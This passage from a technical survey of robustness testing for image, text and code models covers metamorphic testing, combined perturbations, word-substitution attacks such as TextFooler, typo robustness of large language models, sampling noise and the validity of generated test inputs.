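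Tian and colleagues applied nine transformations to the pictures: changes in brightness and contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blurring, fog and rain. Most have a numerical setting. The brightness change adds between 10 and 100 to every pixel, the contrast change multiplies every pixel by 1.2 to 3.0, and rotation turns the picture by 3 to 30 degrees.

DeepTest also combines transformations, repeatedly applying two at a time with random settings and giving priority to those that have raised neuron coverage. For one part of the Chauffeur network, 254 images made this way activated 88% of the neurons, while 7,000 images with one transformation each activated 75%.

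The oracle is a metamorphic relation with a tolerance. If a is the human driver's angle and a′ is the network's output for the transformed picture, the network passes when

(a − a′)² ≤ λ · MSE.

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, and the tester chooses λ. The test flags harmless variation as failure if λ is too small and misses real failures if it is too large. The angles are divided by 25 so that they run from −1 to 1. If Chauffeur's published MSE of 0.06 is on that scale, λ = 1 allows a deviation of about 6 degrees and λ = 5 allows almost 14.

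DeepTest found thousands of violations across the three networks. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the pictures that violated the relation and 0.035 on their originals, or typical errors of about 16 and 5 degrees. Tian and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the violations are probably real errors. But they selected those pictures for their large errors, so some gap was inevitable. The relation also compares the output with the human's angle rather than with the network's output for the original, so a picture that the network already handled badly can count as a violation after a harmless change.

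Tian and colleagues acknowledge that some violations are not errors. If an image is rotated by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle may differ from the original's.

### Where weak inputs lie

An average score for a whole test set doesn't identify the inputs that are at risk. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) measured robustness separately for each picture. They made many variants of each picture by randomly rotating it by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to three pixels in each direction. A picture's *neighbour accuracy* is the share of these variants, including the original, that the network classifies correctly. They call a picture *weak* if its neighbour accuracy is below a cutoff of either 75% or 50%.

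The three CIFAR-10 networks classified 89% to 91% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but 42% of the test pictures were weak at the 75% cutoff and 20% at the 50% cutoff. The same pictures tended to be weak for different networks. For 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 20 points between any two of the networks. This is a further reason to doubt that differential testing will expose every weakness.

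Weak pictures tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. Zhong and colleagues recorded the activations in each network's second-to-last layer and used medians to find a centre for each class. For every picture, they divided the distance to its own class's centre by the distance to the nearest other centre. A ratio close to 1 means the picture is about equally far from both centres. In one CIFAR-10 network, the average ratio was 0.80 for weak pictures and 0.56 for the others.

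They also report that the weaker a picture is, the more classes the network assigns to its variants. They measure this with the Simpson index, the sum of the squared shares of each predicted class, which is lower when the predictions are more varied. If a network assigns two of five variants to class A and three to class B, the index is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it splits them two, two and one over three classes, the index is 0.36. The index had a correlation of at least 0.85 with neighbour accuracy, but much of that correlation follows from how the two are calculated. With ten classes, if the network classifies 90% of a picture's variants correctly, the index must be between 0.811 and 0.82, however the errors are distributed.

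Zhong and colleagues built two detectors that identify weak pictures without needing their labels. The white-box detector is a small network trained to recognise weak pictures from their activations in the original network's second-to-last layer. The black-box detector makes 15 variants of the picture, runs the original network on them, and raises a warning if the Simpson index is low. The table shows their results for a CIFAR-10 network with roughly 5,100 weak test pictures. F1 combines the share of weak pictures found with the share of warnings that are correct.

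| Detector | Weak pictures found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 3,844 | 764 | 79.0% |
| Black-box | 4,714 | 257 | 93.9% |
| Low confidence in the prediction | 1,218 | 206 | 37.6% |

The black-box detector does well because it repeats, on a smaller scale, the measurement that defined the weak pictures. It would still miss a picture whose variants all receive the same wrong class. The last row is for a single fixed confidence cutoff, and a higher one would have found more weak pictures but raised more false alarms. The gap still suggests that testers who rank inputs by uncertainty, as DeepGini does, will overlook many pictures that the network classifies confidently but gets wrong after a small rotation.

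The white-box detector was less successful on three steering networks, which were tested with rain and fog and with DeepTest's tolerance set to λ = 3. Its average F1 was 58.2%. Its highest F1 was 78.9%, on a network with so many weak pictures that random warnings scored 58.6%.

### Why combinations matter and what they cost

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, but fog, motion blur and low light can all affect the same camera image. A network may classify an input correctly under each of two perturbations and fail when they are combined, as the two-input network does near the seed (0.6, 0.5). Adding 0.04 to both inputs, like brightening a picture, gives (0.64, 0.54), which the network correctly assigns to class A. Lowering x1 and raising x2 by 0.02 gives (0.58, 0.52), which it also classifies correctly. The two changes together give (0.62, 0.56), and the network predicts B although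 x1 is still larger than x2. Each perturbation alone reduces the 0.10 margin by 0.08, so the two together exceed it.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of perturbation types. Four types at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 6⁴ = 1,296 *configurations*, or lists of levels such as (2, 0, 5, 1). Testing all of them on 10,000 pictures takes almost 13 million runs of the network. This count assumes that the perturbations are applied in a fixed order, but blurring a noisy picture gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one. With three types, allowing every order raises the number of tests per picture from 216 to 916.

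*Combinatorial interaction testing*, a method from ordinary software testing, partly solves the problem of having too many combinations to test. Testers assume that most failures involve only a few factors, and they build a small set of tests that contains, for example, every possible pair of settings at least once. This finds many failures caused by pairs but doesn't estimate how the network will perform under combinations outside the set.

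### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply that estimate. If perturbations acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under each one would be enough. A network that keeps 90% accuracy under one perturbation, 80% under another and 70% under a third would then keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. For the two-input network, multiplication wrongly predicts success, because each perturbation alone leaves the prediction correct but the combination makes it wrong.

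TestifAI therefore learns how perturbations interact. It runs every test with one or two perturbations, then trains a *random forest* on the results. The forest is a set of 100 decision trees, each of which groups tests with similar severity levels and predicts the share of correct answers in each group. The forest then estimates accuracy for combinations of three or more perturbations. The user can query a whole region, such as every configuration with zoom above level 2.

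Arif and colleagues tested TestifAI on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs, driving scenes and pairs of questions. With three perturbations, TestifAI runs 91 of the 216 tests and estimates the other 125, which saves 58% of the runs. It also stops a test early once the accuracy estimate settles. This raised the total saving to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks but made no difference on the question pairs. With four perturbations, TestifAI would run 171 of the 1,296 tests.

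They report an error of less than 7% when they average accuracy over groups of tests, but errors in opposite directions can cancel in such averages. For single tests, over 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, but that count includes the 91 tests used for training. If all the larger errors fell among the other 125 tests, up to one in six of the estimates for those tests would be off by more than 10 points. The forest was not trained on any tests where all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher, and its largest average error in that region was 10.9 points.

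The forest can't estimate an accuracy below the lowest one measured in its training tests, which used one or two perturbations, because each estimate is an average of outcomes from those tests. It therefore overestimates the network's accuracy when three severe perturbations lower it more than any pair does. Arif and colleagues recommend that testers who suspect such effects run some tests with three perturbations, and their results show that this reduces the error.

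### Searching for severe failures on recognisable inputs

Many of the 1,296 configurations are of little interest because they ruin the input, and failing on an unrecognisable picture is no fault. In a second paper, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, search for configurations that damage performance while keeping the input close to the original. They give each configuration two scores, both scaled from 0 to 1:

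- *Performance loss* is the drop in accuracy, or in the share of problems solved, when the configuration is applied to the whole test set.
- *Fidelity* is the similarity between the perturbed inputs and the originals.

These goals conflict, since heavier corruption usually causes more errors. TESTNAV compares configurations by *Pareto dominance* instead of combining the two scores into one number. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Suppose three configurations have a loss and fidelity of (0.3, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5). The second dominates the third. Neither of the first two dominates the other, because the first has higher fidelity and the second causes more loss. The configurations that no other dominates form the *Pareto front*, and these are the ones a tester would want to inspect.

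TESTNAV looks for the front with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm from 2002:

1. Draw 110 configurations at random and compute both scores for each.
2. Make new configurations by mixing the severity levels of existing ones and changing some levels at random, rounding to whole numbers.
3. Compute the scores of any configuration that has not come up before.
4. Rank old and new configurations together. The first rank contains those that no other dominates, the second contains those that only the first rank dominates, and so on.
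5. Keep the best 110. If only part of a rank fits, prefer configurations whose scores are far from those of the others, so that the search covers the whole front.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Arif and colleagues ran all 1,296 configurations on four benchmarks to establish the true fronts, which contained 12 to 30 configurations. The benchmarks were Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs), QQP (pairs of questions that may mean the same thing), and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The image perturbations were speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, and the text and code perturbations included typos and extra spaces. The code model solved only 23.2% of HumanEval's 164 problems without perturbation, so the performance loss there is measured on about 38 problems.

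They compared TESTNAV with three simpler searches. Random search tries configurations in random order. Greedy search changes one severity level at a time and moves to the best neighbour, restarting when it gets stuck. The genetic algorithm mixes and mutates configurations as TESTNAV does. Greedy search and the genetic algorithm both maximise a single number, the smaller of the two scores.

The table shows the average share of the front found over the course of each search, so a higher number means the search found the front earlier. Each benchmark has two measures of fidelity. For pictures, SSIM compares each perturbed picture with its original, and KID compares the whole set of perturbed pictures with the set of originals. For text and code, chrF counts shared strings of characters and BERT-F1 uses a language model to compare meaning.

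| Benchmark and fidelity measure | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSIM | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| QQP, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| QQP, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
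| MBPP, chrF | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV clearly did best on images, but on text and code it did best in only one of six comparisons. Greedy search did best in all three that used BERT-F1, and the genetic algorithm did best in the other two. Arif and colleagues suggest that TESTNAV's method helps most when the front is broad.

TESTNAV found the complete front up to 2.15 times faster than the simpler searches that also found all of it, but it had to evaluate between 35.8% and 89.3% of all configurations. Evaluating 89.3% saves little over a random search, which needs about 97% on average to find a front of 27 configurations. A tester who wanted only a few severe failures, rather than the complete front, could stop much sooner.

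The comparison also favours TESTNAV somewhat. Arif and colleagues chose TESTNAV's settings by testing 64 combinations on the same four benchmarks, and then used those settings for the genetic algorithm too.

They conclude that a search needs both scores. Searching for performance loss alone scored 0.185 to 0.384, well below random search, because it favors configurations that wreck the input. The evidence against searching for fidelity alone is much weaker. That search scored 0.612 to 0.771, and its best result is higher than any of TESTNAV's, so it must have beaten TESTNAV in at least one comparison.

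The choice of fidelity measure affects which failures the tester sees. On Tiny-ImageNet, the front has 27 configurations under either measure. With SSIM, nine of them use a single perturbation and only six combine three or four. With KID, four use a single perturbation and 16 combine three or four.

Arif and colleagues also tested whether coverage, uncertainty or surprise could guide the search on images. With SSIM as the fidelity measure, TESTNAV found 0.993 of the front on average, k-multisection coverage 0.900, and top-k coverage only 0.496. With KID, TESTNAV and k-multisection coverage both found 0.993. Arif and colleagues conclude that such signals are no substitute for the two scores, but these figures are weak evidence either way, because the budget of 6,480 proposals was five times the number of configurations. A random search that never repeated a configuration would have found the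 entire front.

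## Perturbing text, code and prompts

TESTNAV's perturbations for text and code include typos and extra spaces. Blur and fog can change a pixel slightly, but text is *discrete*, so every edit changes at least one whole symbol. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a tester with white-box access can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along that gradient, as in PGD, usually gives numbers that don't correspond to any word. Most testers therefore make real edits and run the model on each edited input.

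Even a one-letter edit can change the correct answer, as when "The film is not worth seeing" becomes "The film is now worth seeing". Testers can limit the number of edited characters or the share of changed words, or require a minimum similarity score, but none of these limits rules out edits that reverse the meaning.

The outputs differ too, because a model that writes its answer doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes, and two answers with different wording can both be right. The tester therefore needs a rule for marking each answer correct or incorrect. They can ask for the letter of a multiple-choice option, extract the last number from a maths solution, or run a generated program against a set of tests. A perturbation then causes a failure if it changes a correct answer to an incorrect one.

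### Kinds of edits

| Level | Typical perturbations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Neighbouring keys, swapped letters, random capitals | "Write" becomes "Wrihe" |
| Word | Synonyms, changed tenses, split or merged words | "find" becomes "discover" |
| Sentence | Paraphrases, added context, translation into German and back | "Can I" becomes "Do you think I can" |
| Format | Extra newlines, quotation marks around the prompt, naming styles in code | "find_char_long" becomes "findCharLong" |

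Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought such edits together in CheckList, a method and tool for black-box testing of language software. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple labelled examples. A sentiment classifier should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
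- An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the prediction alone, such as a typo.
- A *directional test* makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction. If two questions both ask for the population of England, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one of them means that they are no longer duplicates.

The last two are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. Directional tests also catch some useless models that pass every invariance test. For example, a classifier that labels every pair of questions as duplicates would fail the Turkey test.

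Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, on tweets about airlines. Depending on the model, swapping two neighbouring letters changed 3.8% to 10.4% of predictions, and replacing a place name changed 6.4% to 20.8%. On pairs of questions, BERT and RoBERTa had about 91% accuracy on held-out data, but one typo changed 18.2% of BERT's predictions and 12.0% of RoBERTa's.

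### Choosing which word to change

Random edits mostly hit words that hardly affect the prediction. TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, first ranks the words by importance. It needs only the model's scores. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the score of the correct class y falls:

I(w) = p_y(text) − p_y(text without w).

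If the deletion flips the prediction to another class c, TextFooler adds the amount that c gained, p_c(text without w) − p_c(text).

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "The film has an unpredictable plot" a probability of 0.80 of being positive, which is correct.

| Deleted word | Positive | Negative | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| unpredictable | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 |
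| plot | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| film | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

TextFooler then works down the ranking, skipping common words such as "the":

1. Find up to 50 likely synonyms for the word, using lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together.
2. Keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each one into the text and discard it if a separate model rates the new text as too different in meaning.
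4. If any remaining synonym flips the prediction, choose the one that keeps the text most similar and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the correct class's score most and go on to the next word.

A thesaurus might list both "surprising" and "erratic" as synonyms for "unpredictable". "The film has a surprising plot" is still praise, so a negative prediction would be wrong. "The film has an erratic plot" is a complaint, so a negative prediction would be correct, but TextFooler would count it as a successful attack. Ranking words by importance makes this mistake more likely because the most important word often determines the right answer.

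The similarity check in the printed algorithm is also looser than the one described in the paper's text, because it compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. Small shifts in meaning could therefore add up, as they can in a fuzzer that checks mutations against their parents.

On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing an average of 16.7% of the words. It ran the model about 166 times per review. Many of the changed predictions may not be errors, because replacing words can change what a review means. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks analysed did not preserve the meaning.

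Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, split such attacks into four interchangeable parts: a goal, constraints, a transformation and a search method. TextFooler's goal is to make the model predict the wrong class, its constraints are grammar and similarity to the original text, its transformation replaces words with synonyms, and its search follows the importance ranking. TextAttack implements 16 published attacks this way, so a tester can tighten one attack's constraints without rewriting the rest of it. Researchers still use TextAttack for simpler jobs. For example, *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) used it to insert typos into questions for systems that look up documents before answering.

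### Requiring every version to pass

Program-writing models have a better oracle than most text models because a tester can run the generated program. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, used this to build a robustness benchmark from the HumanEval and MBPP programming problems. They make s random versions of each prompt, usually five, and count a problem as solved only if the model solves all of them. With one answer per version, this gives

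Robust Pass = (problems solved in all s versions) / (all problems).

They also report the *Robust Drop*, which is the fall from ordinary accuracy to Robust Pass, divided by ordinary accuracy.

If the model writes n answers to each version of a problem, the tester can group them into n rounds, each with one answer per version. The problem's score for k attempts is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen rounds is correct for every version. If c of the n rounds meet that standard, the score is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

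The table shows results for CodeGen-16B-mono, a 16-billion-parameter model that is very old by current standards. The syntax and format tests include half of the solution in the prompt, which explains their higher starting accuracy.

| Perturbed part | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, all versions | MBPP, original | MBPP, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
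| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Syntax of the partial code | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Format of the partial code | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

These scores are stricter than the formula suggests, because the model must solve a problem under every kind of perturbation in its category. Descriptions have ten kinds, so the model may have to solve up to 50 versions of a problem. Comparing syntax with format is fairer, since each has six kinds and both start from the same accuracy. The syntax changes lowered the score much more, although they include only edits such as renaming a variable, turning one kind of loop into another, or inserting code that never runs.

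Such edits leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so the correct answer stays the same. The word-level edits are less reliable. In one of ReCode's examples, a synonym tool replaces "string", a programming term for a piece of text, with "chain".

*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) applies the measure to new models. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) adds a less strict variant in which the model has to solve only some of the versions.

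### Large language models under small edits

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models are still sensitive to edits like these. They perturbed eight standard benchmarks and ran open-weight models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families on them, along with two commercial models that newer ones have since surpassed. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure uses the most harmful perturbation in its group, so a typical edit lowers accuracy by less.

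| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits, such as typos and extra spaces, lowered every model's score by a similar amount. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about two points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. *Padding*, which puts spaces, newlines or quotation marks around the prompt, barely affected the commercial models but made the smallest Llama lose more than a fifth of its correct answers.

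Other studies also find that typos usually do some harm, but the amount varies a lot. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text, and heavy keyboard typos lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. One model, Gemma-3-27B, lost less accuracy with heavy typos than with light ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested three model families at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. At 10%, Qwen's score was almost unchanged on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, but scores on reasoning tasks fell more. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that some small models improved slightly under noise and that there was no clear link between model size and robustness.

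The evidence on paraphrases is more mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered open-weight models' scores by about one point or less. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports drops of 6 to 10 points on school science questions for two models with seven billion parameters. The source of the paraphrases may matter. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write theirs and suggest that this may have made some questions easier by standardising the language. A poor paraphrase can also leave out information needed for the answer.

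Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer mistakes overall when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but its drop in accuracy under three word-level perturbations shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Pairs of perturbations can lower accuracy much more than single ones. On MMLU, some pairs lowered the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen by about 45%, and the result depended on which edit came first.

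Small edits can also change which model looks best. One perturbation altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a single swap between neighbouring models as a change. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 with the original order, roughly what two neighbouring swaps would produce. Quotation marks and newlines, however, lowered it to between 0.63 and 0.67.

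*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) uses a stricter standard for a reversal, requiring a lead of at least 10 points in each direction. It compares Qwen2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B under 30 prompt variations. In 16% of the cases where one model had such a lead under one variation, the other had one under a different variation.

### Perturbing the reasoning instead of the question

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models maths word problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level exercises. Each problem came with the first steps of a worked solution, which the models were asked to finish. Aravindan and Kejriwal left the questions unchanged but altered the solution steps in five ways, testing each on 100 problems.

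| Change to the partial solution | Average accuracy, original steps | Average accuracy, altered steps | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% | Ministral 3B, 80% to 22% |
| Different units | 94.8% | 86.2% | Ministral 3B, 83% to 50% |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | Llama 3.1 8B, 90% to 73% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | Ministral 3B, 78% to 63% |
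| Irrelevant extra remarks | 97.8% | 97.4% | Ministral 3B, 99% to 93% |

Wrong calculations did the most harm, mainly to small models. GPT-4o-mini fell from 98% to 73%, GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fall. These results measure whether a model checks the steps it receives, which is a different ability from understanding a misspelled or reworded question. Checking matters when one program passes its partial work to another.

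*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to an altered step. If the solution should read 5 + 3 = 8 but the tester changes it to 5 + 7 = 12, the model may carry on with 12, point out the mistake, or continue with 8 without comment. The last two lead to the same final answer, so the tester can't tell them apart by accuracy.

Some of Aravindan and Kejriwal's results are weaker than the table suggests. They warn that many questions don't state the unit for the answer, so a model that answers in seconds instead of minutes may not be wrong. The test with extra remarks looks too easy, because the altered solution in the printed example still contains the final answer. Ministral 3B scored 99% on the unaltered solutions in that test, compared with 78% to 86% in the others, which suggests that the solutions in that test often contained the final answer.

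The significance marks are also puzzling, because Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 96% to 61% has none, while a fall from 99% to 93% is marked significant at the 99% level. Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that larger models resist wrong calculations much better. The figures are broadly consistent with this, but the fitted trend relies on guesses about the commercial models' sizes.

### Separating the perturbation from chance

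Language models usually choose each token at random, according to calculated probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. If a model answers a question correctly in 90% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will differ in correctness 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A tester who runs the original and perturbed versions once each could therefore report an 18% flip rate for a perturbation that has no effect.

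Running the unperturbed prompt many times as well shows how much the answers vary by chance. The perturbation matters only if it causes more disagreement than that or changes the share of correct answers. If a model is right in 27 of 30 runs on the original prompt and 21 of 30 on the perturbed one, the difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, which is only moderate evidence of an effect on that question. The same average difference over hundreds of questions would be convincing.

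*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses this design to test 26 models on school statistics questions, with 30 runs of each prompt. The differences centred near zero, so the added context did not consistently help or hurt the models. It could still have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

Chance affects worst-case measures even more. A model that solves a problem in 90% of runs will solve it five times in a row only 59% of the time, if the runs are independent. Robust Pass would therefore fall from 90% to 59% even if all five versions of the prompt were identical. A fair comparison would also require the model to solve the unperturbed prompt five times in a row.

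Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable token, but *CLEV* (2025) notes that models produce varying text even with the randomness setting at zero. In that paper's own check, a model judged 100 answers five times each and gave the same verdicts every time but different explanations. Greedy decoding also hides how close a decision was. With two options, the model's answer stays the same if the right answer's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, but flips if it falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

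When comparing models, testers can also give them all the same random numbers, as *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) proposes, so that none gains an advantage by chance.

Romanou and colleagues split the variance in a model's correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. This is one of their main findings, but they ran each prompt only once, so these figures include any sampling randomness. They acknowledge this and call the figures an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations.

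A high share also doesn't mean that a model is unreliable. If a model always answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and answers the remaining question correctly in half of that question's versions, the share is 50%, although the model's accuracy is 99.5%.

Repeated runs show whether an edit had any effect, but not whether its content was the cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. That figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias, because the model also changed 14.1% of its answers, about seven fewer, when they only paraphrased one sentence.

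They therefore recommend comparing a targeted edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the tokens. When they applied this method to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six. The method did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can detect real effects.

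## When a perturbed input is a valid test

A large perturbation can change the right answer as well as the prediction. For the two-input network and the seed (0.6, 0.5), this can happen once the budget exceeds 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the permitted inputs fill a square of side 0.2 around the seed. The network predicts B in the third of the square where 3·x2 exceeds 1 + x1. But B is the right answer in the corner where x2 exceeds x1, which is one eighth of the square.

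| Outcome of a uniform random perturbation at ε = 0.1 | Share |
|---|---|
| The prediction stays A, correctly | 16 in 24 |
| The prediction flips to B, wrongly | 5 in 24 |
| The prediction flips to B, correctly | 3 in 24 |

Of the flips, 37.5% are correct answers, so the real failure rate is about 21% (5 in 24), not 33%. Drawing more samples would not correct this error. A perfect classifier would flip on one eighth of these perturbations, and a tester who counted flips would report that it was not robust at this seed.

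### Four conditions

Researchers use the word "valid" for several properties that don't always go together:

- *Recognisable*: a person who knows the subject can confidently assign the input to one of the task's classes. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define validity this way.
- *Label-preserving*: the right class is still that of the seed.
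- *In distribution*: the input resembles the data that the network learned from.
- *Possible in use*: the system could meet such an input after release.

| Input | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| A house number made from a 5 that people now read as a 1 | Recognisable | Label-preserving |
| An MNIST digit on a faintly grey background, when every original background is black | Label-preserving | In distribution |
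| An incoherent patchwork that an automatic check accepts as similar to the training photographs | In distribution | Recognisable |
| A digitally altered dog that is clearly a dog but looks completely unreal | Recognisable | Possible in use |
| Power-line equipment hidden by a snowstorm | Possible in use | Recognisable |
| Power-line equipment under heavy snow, when the training photographs show none | Possible in use | In distribution |

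A change in the network's prediction is a failure only if the perturbed input is still recognisable and its correct label is unchanged. Whether the input is in distribution or could occur in use affects how much the failure matters.

The power-line examples come from a company that looks for defects in photographs of electrical equipment. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used an image-editing model to add Canadian weather (rain, fog and snow) to photographs from South Korea. Two labellers rejected pictures that had lost important parts of the equipment, looked badly distorted or contained invented objects. The company's experts then checked that each defect was still visible and that no new one had appeared, because the correct answer changes if the editing repairs a cracked insulator. Only 54.2% of the 6,493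 pictures passed.

### What people see in generated tests

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site to label inputs from five test generators. Every input had already changed a classifier's prediction. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers of a *generative model*, a network trained to produce new pictures like those in its training data. DeepJanus changes the curves that make up a digit's outline.

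Two people saw each picture and either chose a class or said that it did not belong to the task. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of inputs that people found recognisable, and the second is the percentage of those inputs that still had the seed's label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
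| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than unrecognisable pictures. Every seed in the house-number task showed a 5. Sinvad's generated images mostly looked real, but only 9% of the recognisable ones still showed a 5, so fewer than one in ten of its reported failures on this task were genuine.

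DLFuzz changes images only very slightly, so it is surprising that half of the recognisable house-number pictures lost their original label. This may be partly because the photographs are small and often include neighbouring digits. Having people label the unperturbed seeds as well would have separated the effect of the photographs from that of the perturbations.

The study is also small. It used 100 pictures per generator for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, all from a single class per task. Riccio and Tonella dropped pictures when the two people disagreed about whether they were recognisable, including about a quarter of the house numbers. These were probably the most ambiguous, so the true share of recognisable house numbers may be lower than reported.

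*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar study with 364 assessors and three types of generative model. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) learns to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. A *diffusion model* starts with noise and removes it step by step. A search adjusted each model's internal numbers until a classifier's prediction changed. The table shows the results for pictures of house numbers with the larger of two starting step sizes.

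| Generative model | Flips | Both assessors found it recognisable | Label also kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| Diffusion model | 95 | 22 | 4 |

The diffusion model produced the most flips but the fewest confirmed failures. With the smaller step it produced only 66 flips, but 15 were confirmed failures. A tester who tuned it to maximise flips would therefore have chosen the worse setting.

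Diffusion models did much better on photographs. With the larger step, they produced 73 flips from pictures of pizza. The assessors recognised all 73, and 63 still showed a pizza. On CIFAR-10, Maryam and colleagues say that diffusion models preserved up to 32 times as many labels as GANs, but their table lists 37 for diffusion models and 5 for GANs, a ratio of about seven.

### Automatic validators

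Checking thousands of tests by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate this, usually with a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same data as the classifier. The VAE tends to reconstruct images poorly when they are unlike the training data, so these validators reject any input whose reconstruction error exceeds a chosen threshold.

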